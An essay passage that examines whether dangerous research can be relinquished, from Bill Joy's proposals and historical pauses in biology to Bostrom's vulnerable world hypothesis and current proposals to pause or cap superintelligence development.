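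Any such rule does harm beyond the discoveries it prevents. Bostrom warns that norms of seeking and reporting the truth are fragile, and that convenient exceptions could weaken them. He thinks this may be the strongest reason for refusing to compromise on free inquiry, and notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. In 2011 he left open whether people should become more selective about the knowledge they promote or remain loyal to open inquiry and accept the harm. A narrow exception for research that could end all inquiry seems easier to defend than general permission to suppress whatever looks harmful.

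The argument from the love of knowledge is based only on comparing knowledge with other knowledge. That is enough to answer someone who is merely curious, but not a woman of eighty who wants the research because it might keep her alive. If she would accept a 10% risk of extinction for a chance of many more centuries, telling her that physicists would lose more than they gained doesn't address her reason for wanting it.

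## Can dangerous research be given up in practice?

A scientist who thinks a line of research is too dangerous can stop working on it. That protects humanity only if nearly everyone else stops too, including people who disagree, people who could make a fortune from it and people dying of something the research might cure.

Joy thought giving up dangerous research would be difficult but possible. He wanted inspectors to check that companies and laboratories had stopped, as inspectors do under some arms treaties, but on a far larger scale and online as well as on site. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and need the courage to expose colleagues who broke it. He expected resistance because genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are mostly commercial and inspectors would see trade secrets. He therefore suggested giving companies new protection for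 their intellectual property.

Joy hoped to build on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons but has never had inspectors. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system. In July 2001, the year after Joy's essay appeared, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. The convention now covers 189 countries and still has no independent body to check on them, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

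### Replies to Joy

Max More, a philosopher who campaigned for longer lives and human enhancement, called relinquishment unworkable and unethical in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought the world's six billion people would never agree to give up such large benefits. He also argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. His ethical objection was similar to the one Bostrom made a quarter of a century later. More wrote that he too worried about the extinction of human beings, but he saw it "happening everyday, one by one", as people aged and died.

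More's best argument is that partial relinquishment could be worse than none. Careful developers would stop while careless or hostile ones carried on, and nobody would have built defences against what the others made. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up their research.

The strength of this argument depends on how much safer the careful developers are. Suppose the risk of extinction from a technology depends only on who builds it first, and is 10% with careful developers and 40% with careless ones. A ban that only the careful are sure to obey then lowers the risk if it has a better than 75% chance of stopping the careless. If the risk with careful developers is 30%, any chance above 25% is enough. A ban could also help by slowing the careless down, which this calculation leaves out. Developers are also poor judges of which group they belong to, since every company in a race can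 believe it is the careful one.

Kurzweil agreed with part of Joy's proposal. He rejected broad relinquishment, or giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology, because he thought enforcing it would require a totalitarian government and the work would move underground. But he supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, or giving up only the most dangerous applications. For example, engineers might agree never to build machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Others hoped to make such machines safe by design. One proposal, mentioned by More, was that tiny machines should stop working without some scarce ingredient. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, thought a self-copying machine that could not mutate would be fairly easy to design.

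Fine-grained relinquishment works best when people can remove the danger and keep the benefit. A nanomachine that can't copy itself could still clear an artery. Superintelligence is much harder to divide, because the general ability that might let it end ageing also makes it dangerous.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid made a different complaint in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They thought Joy wrote as if technologies advanced on their own until they destroyed everyone, ignoring how governments, courts, campaigners and customers also shape what gets built. Genetically modified food, for example, had looked unstoppable until the public, especially in Europe, turned against it.

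This example counts against More too, because it shows that people can turn down a profitable technology. But while European farmers largely gave up modified crops, farmers elsewhere went on to plant about 200 million hectares of them a year. People also tend to respond only after something has alarmed them, which would be too late to prevent extinction.

### Four attempts to stop

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for any other country to do the same. Officials destroyed the stockpile over the next few years. Joy calls this a "shining example" of relinquishment. He explains that the weapons took enormous effort to create but were easy to copy, so developing them would have armed the country's enemies. The United States also gave up very little, since it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

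The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's claim to have given up biological weapons and had assumed the Americans were also hiding their work.

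This is close to what More feared. One side stopped while the other continued for about two decades, and the promise reassured nobody because nobody could check it. Yet the United States has kept to its decision for 57 years and doesn't seem to have suffered for it. The convention allows research on defences, and the Soviet Union never used its new weapons in a war. That result is tolerable for ordinary weapons, but it wouldn't be for a technology that could end humanity the first time somebody cheated.

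The best-known pause in biology began in July 1974, when a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, they all did. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Regulators relaxed the rules as experience showed that the early fears had been exaggerated, and by 1982 diabetics could inject human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

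Asilomar shows that scientists can voluntarily pause research for seven months when they expect to resume it, but not that they would give up a field for good. Most of those involved worked in universities on public grants and had no products to sell yet.

Flu researchers have had a harder time agreeing. After the dispute over altered H5N1 viruses, about forty of them announced in January 2012 that they would stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, the American government stopped funding a wider range of work that might make viruses more dangerous. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new system for reviewing proposals. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt until officials had written a stricter policy. Each pause held among the people it covered, but three in thirteen years suggest that nobody has settled whether the work is worth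 doing. The first pause came after the two teams had made their viruses, so it could prevent only further experiments.

The most ambitious attempt to give up dangerous research concerns mirror organisms, which do not exist. A mirror organism would consist entirely of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread widely and kill people, animals and crops. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, several of whom had once hoped to make a mirror organism, urged that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

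Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman think mirror life will be easier to forgo than nuclear weapons were (*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, 2025). When diplomats discussed atomic energy at the United Nations in 1946, the United States had already destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, and other countries wanted bombs of their own. No one has a mirror organism, and hardly anyone has a good reason to want one. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the main benefit would be a cheaper way to make mirror-image molecules for medicines, and chemists can probably make enough of those without a living organism.

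Restraint on creating mirror life has held so far. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying to create it, although the European Union, the United States and China funded projects as recently as 2019. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years and describes the policy discussion as still emerging.

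It is too early to call this a success, because nobody has yet had to give up anything they were able to do. The hard part will be deciding which earlier steps to forbid. Cuéllar and colleagues want public and private funders to promise not to fund attempts, but they admit that the red lines are unclear and warn that some scientists will have their own research to protect. At a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow limits over a sweeping framework meant to anticipate every danger. Narrow limits are easier to agree on, but they leave more time for the surrounding science to make the last step easy.

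### Why some research was easier to stop

| Research | Who could do it | What they lost by stopping | Did they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons | One government | Little, since it had nuclear weapons | Yes, since 1969 |
| Soviet biological weapons | One government | A weapon it thought its rival still had | No |
| Some gene-combining experiments | Mostly university laboratories | Some months of work | Yes, until they had safety rules |
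| Altered flu viruses | A small number of specialist laboratories | Grants and publications | Yes, for limited periods |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Very little | So far |
| Superintelligence | A few companies and their governments | Possibly vast profits, military power and cures | No |

People stopped dangerous research most readily when few of them could do it, there was little money in it, and they could get most of the benefit another way. A close substitute can even make up for lost profits. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, chemical companies gave up a valuable business in gases that were destroying the ozone layer, partly because they could sell replacements.

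Dangerous research may go ahead even when only a few people are able to do it. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, three years after the organisers of an international summit had called such attempts irresponsible. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment may have discouraged imitators, but the world could learn from his offence because it endangered a few children rather than everyone.

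Advanced AI meets only the first condition. Few companies can train the strongest models, they need specialised chips that even fewer companies make, and their data centres are too large and use too much electricity to hide easily. This makes AI easier to police than biology, where a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. But the companies expect enormous profits, and governments expect military advantages. What people would be giving up is also much harder to define. A laboratory either has a living mirror organism or it doesn't, but AI improves gradually, and nobody knows which improvement would be the dangerous one.

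The prospect of near-immortality makes the third condition harder to meet, because nobody knows whether narrower AI or ordinary medicine could end ageing. Someone who believes neither can will see a ban as a death sentence. A rich man with five years to live who paid for secret research would have little to fear from a long prison term and much to gain.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals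 and at getting governments to cooperate.

He asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home. Physicists in the 1930s couldn't have known that the bombs would require rare materials and large factories. If anyone had been able to make one, people would soon have started destroying cities, because among billions of people a few will always want to. Joy calls this knowledge-enabled mass destruction, and the example shows that people may have avoided it so far by luck.

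Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon if they could. For a 90% chance that none of them succeeds, each person's chance of getting past the police would have to be about one in 76,000. No police force has ever come close to that. If only five organisations could build the weapon, stopping each with 98% reliability would give the same 90% chance. The number of people who must be watched therefore largely determines how much freedom people would lose under a ban.

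Bostrom says the harder case might require everyone to wear a device that constantly records their surroundings, software to look for signs of forbidden work, and officials to step in when it finds any. He doesn't recommend building this system now, and he discusses how badly a government could abuse it. He claims only that if the urn contains certain black balls, a society without such powers would not survive drawing one.

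Nobody knows whether the urn contains such a ball, and preparing for one would have severe drawbacks. A government that could watch everybody could also make itself impossible to remove, especially if its rulers no longer aged. A society might reasonably accept a small risk of disaster to avoid a larger risk of permanent tyranny, or the reverse. Joy hoped to rely mainly on openness and conscience, but he expected that a single person would be able to misuse the technologies he was writing about, and an oath would not stop someone who refused to take it.

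### Building the defences first

People who can't stop a dangerous technology may still be able to influence which technologies arrive before it. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach he called differential technological development. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for a similar approach called "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for "defensive". Good candidates for speeding up include faster vaccines, air filters in public buildings, tests that find new germs in sewage, and software that is hard to break into.

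This answers More's worry about undefended societies without his remedy of accelerating nearly everything. It also requires less agreement than a ban, because a country that installs air filters benefits its citizens even if every other country refuses to.

Joy thought that shields were dangerous in themselves and couldn't be ready in time. He quoted Arthur C. Clarke, who thought a local defence against nuclear missiles might let through only a few percent of them, but that President Reagan's plan for a national shield was nonsense. A few percent would still be a catastrophe. Joy's argument is good against missile shields and self-copying machines that patrol the biosphere, but much weaker against air filters, which can't attack anyone and can fail without making matters worse.

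For AI, protective research is harder to separate from the dangerous kind. Training on human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, was meant to make AI systems do what people want. It also made them pleasant and useful enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people, which helped start the race he now fears. Work on detecting deception or securing models against theft seems less likely to have that effect, though a company with better control over its models may also feel free to build more powerful ones. Ordinary medicine against ageing is arguably a protective technology too, since people with longer to live can wait for a safer launch.

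### Proposals to ban or limit advanced AI

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strictest well-known proposal, a worldwide treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. In their book they suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want countries to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre if its owners will not shut it down. Bostrom notes that the treaty would have no end date, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through it.

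If they are right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, these measures are proportionate. But eight such chips cost only a few hundred thousand dollars, so inspectors would have to watch thousands of businesses and universities, not just a few companies. Banning research on algorithms would mean policing what people write and publish, which is what Dyson objected to in Joy's proposals.

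In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a shorter demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton and Bengio. Unlike Joy, they weren't asking anyone to give up the technology for ever, so someone who hoped for near-immortality could sign without contradiction. But the statement didn't explain who would enforce the prohibition or what would count as agreement, and a few stubborn experts on either side could make a broad consensus impossible.

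On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity as the measure, which is how unsure a model is, on average, when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

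Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

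Kaplan objects to how limits would be measured, not to having them. The objections still matter, because companies that can't agree on how to measure a limit can't tell whether a rival has broken it. A limit that rises as safeguards improve would remove the need to choose an end date in advance, but it would give whoever judged the safeguards a lot of discretion. Two companies also can't make the others follow it.

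### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If campaigners demand a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, people may stop believing the campaigners. Research might move to less careful countries, secret laboratories or the armed forces. Bostrom also fears bad regulation that wastes effort on paperwork, a recession that sets people against each other, and a backlash in which companies play down the dangers and cut off the researchers who study them.

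One of these dangers was tested in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause work on systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company paused, and no catastrophe followed. Yet by late 2026 OpenAI's leaders were proposing limits, so the failed appeal does not seem to have discredited the idea for long.

The risks also depend on how long a pause lasts. The ratings below are not Bostrom's, but they follow from the mechanisms he describes.

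| What could go wrong | Pause of a few months | Ban lasting decades |
|---|---|---|
| People pause too early and won't do so again | Serious | Slight |
| Less careful developers take the lead | Slight, unless they are close behind | Serious |
| Armed forces carry on under an exemption | Moderate | Serious |
| Better chips and methods cause a sudden jump afterwards | Slight | Very serious |
| Enforcement leads to tyranny | Slight | Serious |
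| Other dangers persist that better AI could have reduced | Slight | Serious |
| People now alive never get the benefits | Only if nobody ends the pause | Nearly certain |

Bostrom prefers a short pause by whichever company is ahead. It needs no new law or police, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The plan is weak if the lead is tiny, and when he wrote, he thought it was a few months and that nobody could tell who was ahead. If two countries were equally advanced, he thinks they might both suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. This would be far easier to check than a ban on ideas, and neither country would have to trust the other for long.

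A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom thinks it would be more likely to outlive its purpose, especially if it came from a popular movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A global ban with proper inspections would do more to stop countries from moving the research into their militaries. It would also leave nowhere for the research to continue, so a mistaken ban would be very hard to correct.

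His list isn't a full comparison, and he doesn't present it as one. A harm counts against a pause only if a pause makes it more likely, and several of the harms he lists could happen without one. Countries are already competing over AI, armies are already using it, and a race can produce secrecy and extremism, just as a ban can. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research even if a campaign for a pause fails.

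A short pause and a permanent ban differ most clearly in the danger of what Bostrom calls an overhang. Suppose better chips and methods halve the cost of building a given system every year, even while nobody is allowed to build it. After a six-month pause, developers could afford a project only about 1.4 times as large as before. But a superintelligence that would have cost $10 billion at the start of a ban would cost about $10 million after ten years and less than $10,000 after twenty. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban algorithm research as well as large data centres. If that did not keep costs from falling this far, enforcers would eventually have to monitor nearly everyone instead of a few companies.
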